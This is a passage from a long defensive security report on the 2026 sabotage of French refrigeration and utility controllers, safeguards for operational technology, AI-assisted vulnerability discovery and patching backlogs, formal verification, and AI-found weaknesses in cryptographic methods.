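None of this necessarily requires AI. Lockouts, an old and simple mechanism, stopped most of Storm-0940's password guessing. Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, argues in *Machine Speed is a lie* (MalwareTech, 2026) that existing defences can prevent even the fastest attacks. An assessor can ask for the record of the company's last exercise, preferably one held on a weekend night, and check how many minutes passed between the alert and the account's suspension. If there is no record, the company probably doesn't know how quickly it can respond.

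### Roth's case for removing features

Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, thinks faster reactions won't be enough, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026). He argues that skilled attackers used to be scarce, so they concentrated on valuable targets, and everyone else mostly faced crude automatic scans. Agents now cost so little that attackers can use them to study anyone. They can read through a small firm's custom software, forgotten web addresses and even archived copies of its website, so being obscure no longer offers protection. Roth thinks detection doesn't solve this because an alert may take seconds, while the decision to take a production system offline can still take an hour.

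Roth proposes "defensive minimalism", in which an organisation keeps only the features, plugins, open ports, long-lived credentials and supplier connections it can justify, and withdraws some services altogether. Roth recommends this in addition to basics such as patching and offline backups.

The university campaign supports Roth's argument well. Nobody could have patched the imaging program against a zero-day, and 11 minutes is too short for most response teams. Taking the program off the public internet would have kept the agents from reaching it. That measure also works when no one is awake during the attack, and it doesn't depend on recognising the attacker.

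Minimalism is harder to apply to ConnectWise, because removing Cloud Backup would have protected a customer from the stolen credential but also removed the customer's backups. The customer could have kept the service with narrower permissions, if ConnectWise allowed that, or dropped it and made its own backups, which would have been more work. An organisation can't choose between these options unless it has listed its connections and knows what they are for.

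Detection also helped more in October than Roth's argument might suggest. Huntress noticed the backup application signing in from an unfamiliar hosting address, warned the public, and found the passwords that would have let the intruders return until 2028. Detection came too late to prevent the first sign-ins, but it shortened the time the intruders could stay.

Removing a feature causes the most disruption when people use it. A manufacturer might have a portal through which 200 suppliers send invoices, built nine years ago by a contractor who has since left. Closing the portal and taking invoices by email would remove a site that agents could break into, but would create a new opportunity for phishing and fake invoices. The company would do better to keep the invoice form, put it behind a strong login, and delete the document search, the password-hint page and the test account. This would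 give agents much less to attack, with little effect on the suppliers.

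## Protecting the controllers that run physical infrastructure

Taking systems off the public internet matters even more for operational technology (OT), because an intruder can cause physical damage, such as a fire. OT is also harder to protect. Most advice for office networks assumes that a company can restart a machine at night, replace it after five years and require its user to log in with a hardware key. Freezers, pumps and turbines seldom fit those assumptions.

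### Why these machines are harder to protect

Companies buy industrial equipment to last, and they often keep using it after its software is obsolete. The AK-SM 800, a refrigeration controller from the Danish company Danfoss, has a control page built with Flash, a browser plug-in discontinued in 2020. Danfoss stopped supporting the controller in 2023. In early October 2026, 527 AK-SM 800 controllers were still online in France, according to IPinfo's *France's Supermarket Fridges Were Vulnerable Online for Months* (2026).

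Controllers have weak logins because their designers expected them to sit on a closed network. Many ship with the same published password, and some accept commands without checking who sent them. An attacker who can reach one of these controllers can operate it much as a technician would, so there may be no malware to detect.

Refrigeration software goes unpatched partly because installing an update can mean taking the equipment out of service, according to the security company SecurityScorecard, cited in Help Net Security's *Hackers abuse refrigeration controllers to send spam and route proxy traffic* (2026). Among the newer Danfoss controllers online in France, the share with every known fix rose only from 14 to 24 percent between late March and early October.

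Shops have good reasons to connect their freezers. European rules require time-stamped temperature records and an alarm for abnormal rises, and a remote connection saves the refrigeration contractor a visit, as Infosecurity Magazine's *French Supermarket Cyber-Attack Impacts More Refrigeration Controllers* explains. But installers often connected them in the riskiest way. Manuals for controllers from Copeland, an American maker, and its Italian brand Dixell included instructions to open the units to the internet and listed a VPN (a private, encrypted connection) only as an option, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers target French blood service fridges following supermarket attacks* (2026). Contractors supplied the Danfoss system at the French chain Coopérative U, so a shop could depend on an exposed controller without anyone on its staff knowing.

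Many operators are also small. A village waterworks may have two employees and no IT security staff. Tenable found that hackers had repeatedly compromised small water utilities and rural energy operators because many of them connected their controllers directly to the internet, according to The National's *Trail of Iran's fridge hackers traced to US equipment* (2026). Attackers can search for a type of equipment instead of choosing a victim, so an operator can become a target simply because its equipment is visible online, as Muhammad Yahya Patel of Huntress points out in Tom's Guide's *Après la cyberattaque des supermarchés, les experts craignent le pire*.

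### The attack on French refrigeration

On the night of 11–12 October 2026, attackers changed the settings of refrigeration controllers at about 700 sites in France. They misused the defrost function, which normally warms the cooling parts briefly to melt ice. At a supermarket near Bordeaux, they raised freezer settings from −22°C to 150°C. A technician saw several settings change every second, which suggests automation. Some units reached 50°C, and at least 15 fires broke out.

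France's cyber crisis coordination centre, C4, published its findings on 9 November. C4 brings together the national cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the military's cyber command and procurement agency, and the foreign and domestic intelligence services. According to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Après le sabotage des systèmes frigorifiques, les infrastructures industrielles françaises* (2026), the victims included Carrefour, Leclerc and Intermarché supermarkets, butchers, a slaughterhouse and several food factories. C4 put the food losses at several tens of millions of euros, which is a rough figure. Reuters reported a similar figure from a single supermarket owner.

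The attackers also hit Schneider Electric controllers at small hydroelectric plants that night, with effects that C4 called moderate. C4 did not disclose how many plants were hit or which ones, according to Révolution Énergétique's *Des petites centrales hydroélectriques françaises victimes de cyberattaques attribuées à l'Iran*. Such controllers generally run valves, pumps and turbines, so "moderate" could mean anything from a blank screen to a stopped turbine.

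Outdated software was the first suspected cause. Danfoss said that many of the affected units no longer received updates or were running old versions, according to The Korea Times' *Investigators hunt French supermarket fridge hackers, no claim of responsibility* (2026). This explanation was plausible because, according to IPinfo, 1,331 Danfoss control pages in France were open to the internet five days before the attack, and 85 percent of them ran software with known flaws.

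ANSSI's head, Vincent Strubel, later told French senators that the attackers had exploited controllers connected directly to the internet with weak passwords, not the published flaws. If he is right, a fully updated controller with a weak password would have been vulnerable too. Laurence reported in *Cyberattaque des frigos* that ANSSI has advised against exposing industrial systems in this way since 2014 but has no power to make supermarkets comply.

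### The case against Shahid Kaveh

The method was so simple, probably no higher than OC2 on RAND's scale, that some specialists at first doubted a state was involved. Ken Munro of the British security firm Pen Test Partners told Reuters that the attack could be "kids messing around", and asked why a state would attack only some of France's fridges.

C4 blamed Shahid Kaveh, a unit in the cyber command of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The attackers had used their servers to scout Schneider Electric equipment, and investigators found traces of Farsi on the servers. CyberbanNews, a propaganda outlet linked to the unit, publicised the attack on 13 October. The unit had scouted Schneider Electric systems on a large scale in April 2026, including in France, and since June 2024 it had possessed scripts that could control Siemens and Rockwell equipment, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *La France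 accuse l'Iran d'avoir saboté les frigos de 700 supermarchés* (2026).

The Farsi and the propaganda would be weak evidence alone. The shared servers are better evidence, but outsiders can't fully check them. Reuters could not establish exactly how the French had reached their conclusion, according to The Straits Times' *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks*. Three people told Reuters that Microsoft had privately tied Iran to the attack at least two weeks earlier. If so, a second investigator reached the same conclusion, though Microsoft declined to comment. The attribution is fairly well supported, and the crude method doesn't count against it much, because state hackers such as Russia's Centre 16 also look for weak passwords.

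Iran routinely denies carrying out cyberattacks. Its mission to the United Nations did not reply to Reuters, and some Iranian media called the French accusation unfounded, according to TechRadar's *La France accuse l'Iran d'avoir piraté les congélateurs de 700 supermarchés* (2026).

Shahid Kaveh usually claims its attacks under the names of invented activist groups. Outlook India's *Shahid Kaveh* (2026) lists CyberAv3ngers, Soldiers of Solomon, Mr. Soul and Cyber Isnaad Front. CyberAv3ngers became known in November 2023, when it displayed political messages on Israeli-made Unitronics controllers at American water facilities. Many of the controllers still had default passwords. The United States sanctioned the cyber command's chief, Hamid Reza Lashgarian, a few months later, and Paris prosecutors are now seeking international arrest warrants. Sanctions evidently didn't stop the unit, so operators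 shouldn't count on warrants to stop it.

### The second wave and the blood banks

On 1 and 2 November 2026, another wave of attacks hit more than 100 establishments, including supermarkets in Belgium, Sweden, Ireland and several other European countries. On 2 November, someone who had compromised a refrigeration equipment supplier also raised the temperature and defrost thresholds in cold rooms at three French blood banks. The French Blood Establishment, which supplies about 1,900 healthcare facilities, noticed the change through its own monitoring and moved the blood and plasma elsewhere without losing any, according to Help Net Security's *Cyberattack hits French blood banks* (2026).

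The French accusation against Iran concerns the October attack, and nobody has established who attacked in November. The pro-Russian groups NoName057(16) and Z-Pentest claimed the supermarket attacks, but investigators have not confirmed the claim or linked those attacks to the blood banks. From 20 to 30 October, the security company Lupovis saw login attempts against Danfoss controllers, most of them using the factory passwords, from hosting networks that Russian hackers had used before. A second group could easily have copied the October attack by then, because news reports had named the equipment and the passwords were public.

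Ransom-ISAC, which analysed another intrusion from the same night, found that the attackers had logged in with a factory administrator password. They made 743 changes to 31 devices and sent commands to mute the alarms and lock the keypads. Anyone at one of the devices might have been unable to correct it from the keypad.

### Water, power and the Siemens warning

Similar attacks had already reached American utilities. Jacobs (2026) reported in *Iran-linked hackers are now targeting industrial controllers in US infrastructure* that since at least March 2026, hackers had been using the manufacturer's own engineering software to alter Rockwell controllers that were open to the internet. The targets were in water, energy and local government. A few victims suffered disruption and financial loss, according to CISA's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across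 US Critical Infrastructure* (2026). CISA and its partner agencies blamed Iranian-affiliated hackers and compared the attacks with Shahid Kaveh's earlier ones, but did not name that unit as the attacker.

Reports give different dates for the summer's attacks, possibly because they describe separate incidents. Reuters places attacks on American water treatment plants in July, while TechRadar dates a coordinated attack on more than 30 Minnesota water utilities to August. A Wall Street Journal investigation, summarised in Proto Thema's *Οι χάκερ του Ιράν χτυπούν πλέον πραγματικές υποδομές*, found that operators in small Midwestern towns had temporarily lost access to their control panels.

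A small British power plant was shut down for four days after a cyberattack. The National dates the shutdown to July and TechRadar to August. It probably happened in July but wasn't public until August, when ITPro's *Iran power plant closure is a warning to all businesses* places the first news of it. The National names Shahid Kaveh as the attacker, while ITPro refers only to Iranian hackers. The government confirmed that the incident involved a small generator and never endangered the wider energy system. It has not disclosed whether the intruders affected the control system or the operator disconnected the plant as a precaution. The incident therefore counts as a successful disruption but does not prove that the hackers could control the generator.

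Refrigerators also failed overnight at shops on US military bases in August. Officials suspect Iran, but the Pentagon has not confirmed that a cyberattack caused the failures, according to MTPR's *France accuses Iran of cyber 'sabotage' in fridge attacks* (2026).

The same month, the NSA, the FBI, CISA and other US agencies warned that attackers were preparing to target Siemens S7 controllers in the United States. The attackers were scouting installations and developing tools with AI-generated scripts disguised as legitimate monitoring software, according to PC Gamer's *This is not a theoretical risk—it is an active threat*. The agencies described preparations, not a successful attack on a factory or waterworks. But writing software for an unfamiliar controller used to take a specialist, and AI may now let attackers target new brands much faster, so operators can't rely on owning a make that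 nobody has attacked yet. They also need to know which programs are supposed to communicate with their controllers, because a malicious script can look like a monitoring tool.

### Which safeguards would have helped the supermarkets

In November, CISA and four other US agencies published advice on refrigeration systems. Help Net Security's *US agencies warn attackers are targeting refrigeration systems that protect food* (2026) lists their recommendations, which start with taking controllers off the internet and end with temperature limits and alerts. The table applies the main safeguards for OT to the October attack, assuming that Strubel's account of the cause is correct.

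| Safeguard | Likely effect in October | A simple check |
|---|---|---|
| Find exposed controllers | None alone, but the next step depends on it | Compare the equipment list with an outside scan |
| Take them off the internet | Prevented the attack by this route | Try to open the control page from a phone on mobile data |
| Control remote access | Prevented it, unless the attackers broke into a contractor first | Try the factory password, and ask who can connect |
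| Segment the network | Little, because the controllers were directly exposed | Try to reach a controller from an office computer |
| Set physical limits | Limited the heating and probably prevented most fires | Have a technician test the cut-out on an empty unit |
| Keep manual operation possible | Limited the losses where someone could reach the equipment in time | Disconnect the controller and run one unit by hand |
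| Rehearse | Shortened the time before staff restored cooling | Ask how long the last exercise took |

### Finding controllers and taking them offline

An operator can find many exposed controllers with the same public search engines that attackers use. In April 2026 the scanning company Censys found more than 5,200 Rockwell controllers online, about three-quarters of them in the United States. In October it counted 1,825 Danfoss control pages in France, while IPinfo counted 1,331. The counts differ because the two companies scan differently. Both counts are probably too low, and neither measures how many controllers an attacker could take over. Staff should also look inside the equipment cabinets, because a contractor may have installed a modem that no scan of the company's known addresses would find.

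Operators can act quickly once they have a reason to. Of IPinfo's 1,331 French pages, 1,019 had been open at the same address six months earlier. Two days after the attack, only 316 of the 1,331 remained. Censys measured a similar drop of 71 percent. Infosecurity Magazine's *France* reported that old and updated versions disappeared at about the same rate, so operators had evidently disconnected the controllers instead of updating them. Censys thought this was probably the best choice.

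The improvement was smaller outside France, where IPinfo saw 25 percent of the Danfoss pages disappear over about the same period, although the attack was international news. By 5 November, after the second wave, Censys had measured a 53 percent fall in exposed controllers across the Danfoss and Copeland/Dixell products, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA, FBI Urge Action to Protect Industrial Refrigeration Networks* (2026).

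Cutting the connection also cuts off the contractor who watches for faults, and may interrupt the temperature records that the law requires. CERT-FR, the ANSSI service that publishes security alerts, told shops to check their insurance terms before cutting the connection. It also warned that a factory reset isn't enough, because an attacker can return to an exposed controller that no longer receives updates. A shop needs to have a safer connection in place before the contractor asks to restore the old one.

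Figures on how well utilities comply with security rules are older and less direct. In May 2024 the US Environmental Protection Agency said that more than 70 percent of the water systems it had inspected since the previous September were violating basic requirements of the law on risk assessments and emergency plans. Some had never changed their default passwords. The inspected systems were not a random sample, so the rate among all utilities may be different. The law also mainly requires documents, and a waterworks with a complete emergency plan can still have its pump controller on the internet.

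### Controlling remote access and segmenting the network

Contractors often need to reach a controller from outside. CERT-FR recommends that they connect through a secure VPN, so that the control page is never exposed to the public internet. Each technician should have a separate account with phishing-resistant authentication, and the operator can keep the connection closed except during agreed work. Allowing connections only from the contractor's network addresses is easier to set up, but CERT-FR and Ireland's cybersecurity centre both regard it as a temporary measure, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Cyber Threats to Refrigeration Systems*.

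The attack on the blood banks came through a supplier, which shows the limit of this safeguard. Anyone who breaks into the systems of a contractor that looks after 80 shops gains access to all of them. The contract should require the contractor to protect its own accounts and report a breach immediately, and the operator should be able to cut off the contractor's access without the contractor's help.

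Segmentation protects against a different route, in which the intruder enters through the office network and crosses to the machinery, as Volt Typhoon appeared to be preparing to do. Freezers and pumps should therefore have their own network. The attackers in October didn't need to go through an office network, because the controllers could be reached directly from the internet.

### Limits that software cannot override

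Some safeguards still work after an attacker has full control of the software. For example, an electrician can wire a separate thermostat into the power supply of a freezer's defrost heater, so that the heater loses power above, say, 15°C. The attacker can set the controller to 150°C, but the heater still switches off. Someone would have to open the machine to change the thermostat's limit.

Setting limits on devices below the main controller, as the US agencies advise, can be nearly as good, but only if the controller has no permission to change those limits. If one administrator password gives access to both the controller and those devices, an attacker who has it can remove the limits and then raise the temperature.

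The thermostat wouldn't keep the food frozen if an attacker switched off the cooling, but the freezer would warm to room temperature over hours and without catching fire, giving staff time to move the stock. Engineers fit pressure-relief valves to boilers and mechanical overspeed trips to turbines for the same reason, and a waterworks can choose a dosing pump too small to deliver a dangerous amount of chlorine.

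An attack on a small Norwegian dam shows how much physical design matters. In April 2025, hackers fully opened a valve there for about four hours before anyone noticed. Norway's security service later blamed pro-Russian hackers. Better monitoring would have shortened the incident, but the extra water did no damage because the riverbed could carry many times that amount.

Alarms also need to be independent of the controller. In October the attackers disabled automated alerts, according to Outlook India. Researchers had also shown that flaws in a Danfoss controller could let an intruder stop the cooling while displaying false temperatures. An alarm that takes its reading from the controller may therefore stay silent while the food thaws. A cheap separate sensor with its own connection to the manager's phone would still work. The blood banks avoided losses because separate monitoring detected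 the change, which the supplier's monitoring had apparently missed.

### Running the equipment by hand

After an alarm, staff have to restore cooling. If the intruder has locked the keypad, they need a switch that bypasses the controller and runs the compressor from a simple thermostat. Similarly, a waterworks whose operators have lost their screens can keep supplying water if the pumps have hand switches and somebody can read the tank level from a gauge. Manual operation takes more people, because one person at a screen may normally look after a dozen sites.

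Some plants can't run by hand for long, and the attacker may have destroyed the equipment that staff would normally use. In Poland in December 2025, attackers damaged remote terminal units, the devices that connect an energy site to its operator's control room. *Poland energy sector cyber incident highlights OT and ICS security gaps* reports that operators could no longer monitor or control the sites. A backup of the settings doesn't help if the device no longer starts, so operators also need spare units and a supplier who can deliver more. Waiting weeks for a part could leave people without heat in midwinter. A smaller plant attacked the same day supplies heat to 50,000 residents, according to CERT Polska's *Follow-up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026).

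Rehearsal shows whether there are enough people and equipment. Suppose one contractor looks after 80 shops and has ten technicians, and each visit takes 90 minutes including the drive. If attackers hit all 80 in one night, each technician has eight shops to visit, and the last shops get their cooling back after 12 hours. Hiring two more technicians would save less than two hours. Teaching each shop's manager to use the bypass switch could avoid most of that wait, if the manager lives nearby and has a key to the plant room.

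## Finding and repairing flaws before attackers use them

Intruders got into the French freezer controllers through weak passwords, but others exploit mistakes in the software itself, like the zero-day that AI agents found in a medical imaging program. Maintainers can repair a flaw before anyone attacks it, provided they hear about it first and their users install the repair in time.

### What happens after someone finds a flaw

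A researcher who finds a flaw normally reports it privately to the software's maintainers, who reproduce the problem, write a repair (a patch), check that it breaks nothing else, and release it. Every organisation that runs the software then has to install the patch. By convention, the finder publishes the details 90 days after discovery or, if a patch comes sooner, about 45 days after the patch.

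Releasing a patch also helps attackers. Anyone can compare the old version with the new one, and the changed lines show roughly where the mistake was. An attacker who works out the rest can break into systems that still run the old version. AI models read code quickly, so finding the flaw this way takes less time than it used to. *Frontier AI* (2026), from New Zealand's NCSC, warns that organisations have less time to patch newly published flaws and should assume that someone will get in.

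After a recent Linux flaw was repaired, attackers could read the repair for about two weeks while many administrators had no official update to install. A researcher at Anthropic had reported the flaw, which was about ten years old and could give an outsider full control of some servers without logging in. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), the repair changed four lines of code. Linux's developers released it in mid-October, but on 31 October Ubuntu and Red Hat, two of the most widely used versions of Linux, were still working on theirs. Marcus Hutchins found about 2.1 million servers with the relevant network feature switched on, and saw scanning that looked like a search for this flaw.

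Administrators could still protect themselves by turning off the feature or blocking a rare type of network traffic at the firewall. As of 6 November, Hackaday knew of no mass exploitation.

AI speeds up finding flaws much more than installing patches. A developer can search for flaws by running a thousand copies of a model at once. To install a patch, a hospital has to test it with its own software, find an hour when the server can be down, and keep someone on hand in case the update fails. Repair deadlines like CISA's help the hospital decide what to install first but don't shorten the work.

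### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched the largest known defensive programme, Project Glasswing, on 7 April 2026. The plan was to let organisations that maintain important software use Claude Mythos Preview before attackers had anything as good (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). The 11 launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. In June it began expanding the programme to roughly 200 partners (Tolomia, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*, 2026). In October it merged Glasswing into its wider scheme of vetted access for defenders.

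CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software by October. More than 33,000 of these are rated critical or high severity. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times as large, because only some partners answered its survey.

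The number of repairs is much smaller. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports just over 9,300 patches, based on data from 33 organisations. That is about seven patches for every 100 flaws, but it is only a rough repair rate because one patch can fix several flaws and the partners may have fixed more since they answered.

Some partners did far better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single release of its Firefox browser, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Mozilla employs engineers who know the code, and most copies of Firefox update automatically, so it controls nearly every step from discovery to installation.

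In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier called the project a fantastic PR move, found something "fishy" in the low number of patches, and objected that Anthropic wouldn't release details. Anthropic does publish a ledger of hashes, so when it later reveals a flaw, outsiders can check that the description matches an earlier entry. Until then, they can't tell whether the entry describes a serious flaw, a trivial one or a mistake.

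### Where a batch of flaws gets stuck

Anthropic's scans of open-source software are easier to follow because its dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) counts everything its models found in the year to 2 November 2026.

| Stage reached | Flaws | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| A model suspects a flaw | 37,966 | Computing time |
| An outside security firm reviews it | 6,376 | An expert who can reproduce it |
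| The firm confirms it | 6,009 | The same expert's judgement |
| The maintainers receive a report | 5,087 | A written report, or direct disclosure without review |
| The maintainers reply | 3,635 | Someone with time to read it |
| The maintainers release a patch | 629 | A repair that breaks nothing else |
| Users install the patch | Unknown | Work by every organisation affected |

Most of the batch is still awaiting human review. Anthropic sent 3,225 findings straight to maintainers without outside review, which leaves about 28,000 that nobody has reviewed or reported. Maintainers also have a large backlog and have patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them.

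More reviewers would shorten the queue of suspected flaws awaiting review but lengthen the queue of flaws awaiting repair. In open-source projects, repairs fall to maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. In May, Anthropic said that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average and that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Walton, 2026) quotes a message from Jeremy Stanley, who works on several open-source projects, describing a "seemingly unending deluge" of AI-assisted reports. Stanley added that maintainers were also using AI to write repairs, which may eventually shorten the repair queue.

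Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* promised to shift the company's support from finding flaws towards fixing them and getting the patches installed. But in October Anthropic also launched OSS Scanner, which sends results to open-source projects that sign up and leaves more of the checking to them. The maintainers of curl, which a vast number of other programs use to transfer data, had assessed 25 of its 34 published reports by early November. They decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and rated the other six low severity, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

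That is far below the 94.2 percent of reviewed findings that outside firms confirmed. But the two figures measure different things. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the firms' figure includes duplicates and real bugs that the maintainers don't intend to fix. The lower figure also comes from a single well-tested project, which is a small sample.

Patrick Garrity, who wrote the VulnCheck analysis, counted only 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's ledger and called the result a "staggering failure". The ledger lists fewer than a fifth of the findings, which may explain why the dashboard's total is higher. According to Garrity's data, Anthropic's models added about 215 suspected flaws a day between 8 September and 2 November. At that rate, they added more suspected flaws in three days than maintainers had patched in the whole year.

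In its ledger, Anthropic uses "duplicate" for a flaw that its own models found twice. Duplicates jumped from two to 1,670, and Garrity also took this as a sign that other people were finding the same flaws first, but the jump isn't evidence of that.

The last row of the table matters most for security, and nobody has filled it in. IBM and Red Hat are working on this stage through a programme called Lightwell, which has found and fixed more than 400 flaws in common Java libraries. It rewrites each patch to work with the older version a company still runs, so the company doesn't have to upgrade first. According to Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026), the two companies haven't said which libraries were affected or how serious the flaws were, and organisations outside the programme have to wait for the public release.

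### Government code and other programmes

Britain's Project DROMOS uses AI to search for flaws in government software. techUK says the project's pilot uncovered hundreds of potential issues. The UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* probably describes the same pilot, although it doesn't use the name. Teams from nine government organisations met weekly for a month and scanned code that their departments had already published. They made 407 findings and spent £13,000 on running the models, or about £32 per finding, excluding staff time.

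One team passed each program through six AI agents in turn, and each agent challenged the previous one's conclusions. In one case an agent downgraded a finding because a backup mechanism was in place. A person then checked the remaining findings. One of the worst flaws let an outsider run commands on the system that builds a government service, just by posting a specially written comment on a proposed code change. The departments have repaired all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407 findings.

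This record is much better than Glasswing's, but the task was easier because the departments run the services themselves and didn't have to wait for thousands of outside people to install fixes. The pilot covered only public code, and the next phase will include private code, which may hold more flaws because fewer people have looked at it.

Finding flaws with AI can take considerable staff time. The UK AI Security Institute tested its own systems with AI and found a serious chain of weaknesses for less than £150 in running costs. But having models read source code, though easy to set up, took more staff time than any other approach, because only the most experienced engineers could tell which reports were important.

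In October, OpenAI used an unreleased model to search Linux for flaws. For about $1.2 million, the model found 2,300 suspected flaws, reproduced 1,700 of them, and produced 948 working exploits that give an ordinary user account full control of the machine. Hackaday reports that OpenAI is submitting patches, starting with the most critical. OpenAI also advised treating any ordinary account that a well-resourced attacker might obtain on an unpatched machine as an administrator account. Until those patches are installed, giving each account only the access it needs protects a Linux server less than its owner probably assumes.

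DARPA, the US military's research agency, had already shown that AI could both find and repair flaws. In the August 2025 final of its AI Cyber Challenge, the competing systems found 54 of 70 planted flaws and repaired 43 without human help, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. By October 2025, Google DeepMind's CodeMender, an agent that writes repairs, had contributed 72 repairs to open-source projects. These numbers are much smaller than this year's, but both programmes counted working repairs, which are harder to produce than reports of flaws.

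### Proving that a flaw is absent

Ordinary testing involves running a program on many inputs and looking for crashes. Testers can't try every input, so a rare mistake may go unnoticed for decades. Formal verification uses a mathematical proof to cover every possible input at once.

Suppose a program receives messages that each begin with a number giving the message's length. An attacker might send a ten-byte message with its length given as a thousand bytes, to make the program read memory it shouldn't. A tester would try several false lengths. In formal verification, an engineer first writes a specification, which is the property the code should have. Here, the specification is that the program never reads past the end of a message, whatever its stated length. Somebody then writes a proof that the code has this property, and a small separate program checks every step of the proof.

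Such proofs used to take too much work for most software. The best-known example, the proof of the seL4 operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years. AI suits this work because its mistakes do little harm. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that the proof checker rejects an invalid proof, however convincing it looks, and the model has to try again.

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, announced machine-checked proofs for 123 open-source libraries. RBC-Ukraine, a news agency, reports that Claude turned the libraries' existing tests into specifications and proved that 239 entry points, the places where other software calls a library, wouldn't crash under stated conditions. The proofs cover the compiled machine code, so they don't depend on the compiler translating the program correctly. An independent tool called Rocq checked them.

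The project also found hundreds of bugs that normal testing had missed. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than two gigabytes of memory. Claude repaired bugs and then verified the repaired version with a proof. These repairs may be the most useful result so far, because they can benefit anyone who uses the libraries.

The proofs themselves apply less widely, covering programs that do one thing at a time, run on RISC-V chips in a simulated Linux environment, and receive inputs up to a set size. Most servers use other chips, for which a compiler produces different machine code. The proofs also rule out only the failures that the specification covers. A login program could be proven never to crash and still let in anyone who leaves the password blank.

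Stronger specifications have gaps too. *Who Watches the Watchers* describes a file compressor with a proof that compressing any file under one gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. The proof doesn't cover what happens when the decompressor receives a malicious file that the compressor never made, which is what an attacker would send.

Buyers should therefore ask which parts of a product have proofs and what those proofs establish. *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (Symbolic Software, February 2026) reported five vulnerabilities in encryption libraries from Cryspen, a company that promotes its verified code. Cryspen responded with an article on the strengths and limits of formal verification, and the two companies dispute each other's conduct. For a small, stable component that reads untrusted files, a proof is still better evidence than any number of tests.

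### When the encryption itself weakens

A patch can correct a programmer's mistake, but sometimes the mathematics behind an encryption method turns out to be weaker than anyone thought. Even software that implements the method correctly is then vulnerable, and the method has to be replaced everywhere it is used.

In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a method for digital signatures, which prove that a message or software update comes from the stated sender. A team that included researchers at Leiden University had designed HAWK to resist quantum computers (Leiden University, *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*, 2026). Sufficiently powerful quantum computers, which don't exist yet, would break most of the signatures now in use. HAWK had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a US standard.

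Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found the attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000, working with a researcher who wasn't an expert in this kind of cryptography. HAWK relies on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and the model found a hidden symmetry in it that lets an attacker search for the secret key faster. For HAWK-256, a small version, the expected work fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remain impractical to break, but restoring the intended security would mean doubling their size, and small keys were one of HAWK's attractions.

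Nobody had deployed HAWK, and its designers withdrew it the next day, so the review process worked. The attack doesn't affect the other candidates. Mythos also found an attack on AES, the cipher that protects much of the world's stored data and internet traffic. This attack is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones, but it works only against a weakened version with seven of the usual ten rounds of scrambling, and it needs an impossible amount of data. Mythos found it in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. Cryptographers may soon have a backlog of unchecked results, as open-source maintainers already do.

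Attacks on older encryption have also improved a little. RSA, which still protects many websites and software updates, depends on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its two prime factors. In September 2026 PostQuantum.com reported that Claude had helped to factor RSA-896, a public challenge number 896 bits long, 16 days after the smaller RSA-260 was factored. Before these two results, the record had been 829 bits, set in 2020. RSA keys in use normally have at least 2,048 bits, and by the usual estimate for the standard method, factoring a 2,048-bit key would take tens of billions of times as much work as factoring RSA-896. These results don't endanger current keys, but a better factoring method could.

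The main precaution is moving to quantum-resistant methods. NIST published its first three standards for these methods in August 2024, and none of them relies on HAWK. Britain's NCSC wants organisations to find out where they use vulnerable encryption by 2028, move their most important systems by 2031 and finish by 2035. TechUK reports that the NCSC restated this timeline in November 2026, which suggests the agency doesn't yet see the AI results as a reason to hurry.

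Progress toward quantum-resistant cryptography is uneven. By late 2025, more than half of the human web traffic that Cloudflare handled used quantum-resistant methods to agree on keys, because browser makers and large hosting companies could switch them on for all their users. Digital signatures are further behind, and they are harder to replace in equipment such as a pump controller that will run for 20 years and accepts only updates signed in the old way. An attacker who could forge that signature could use the update system to install malicious code.

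A state can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it years later, and no later repair will protect the recording. A ministry should therefore move its long-lived secrets to new encryption first. HAWK also shows that a new method can fail, so many engineers combine an old method with a new one so that an attacker has to break both. An assessor can ask an organisation for a list of where it uses encryption, then ask it to replace one method on a test system. If that takes six months, the organisation couldn't respond quickly to a real break.

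### Will attackers or defenders gain more?

Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand* quotes Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, as saying "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively". The reasoning is that a program contains a limited number of flaws, and its makers can search the code before release, when attackers can't see it, and remove flaws faster than they add them. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* goes further, arguing that cheap proofs that code is correct could replace much urgent patching. Galois sells such work, but its argument is sound for components that rarely change.

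The argument that attackers have the advantage starts with the machines already in use, where an attacker needs only one unpatched flaw while a defender has to deal with all of them. VulnCheck warns that adversaries may independently find and exploit flaws that are still waiting in a queue. AI also helps companies write much more software, and nobody knows whether they will remove flaws from it as fast as they add them.

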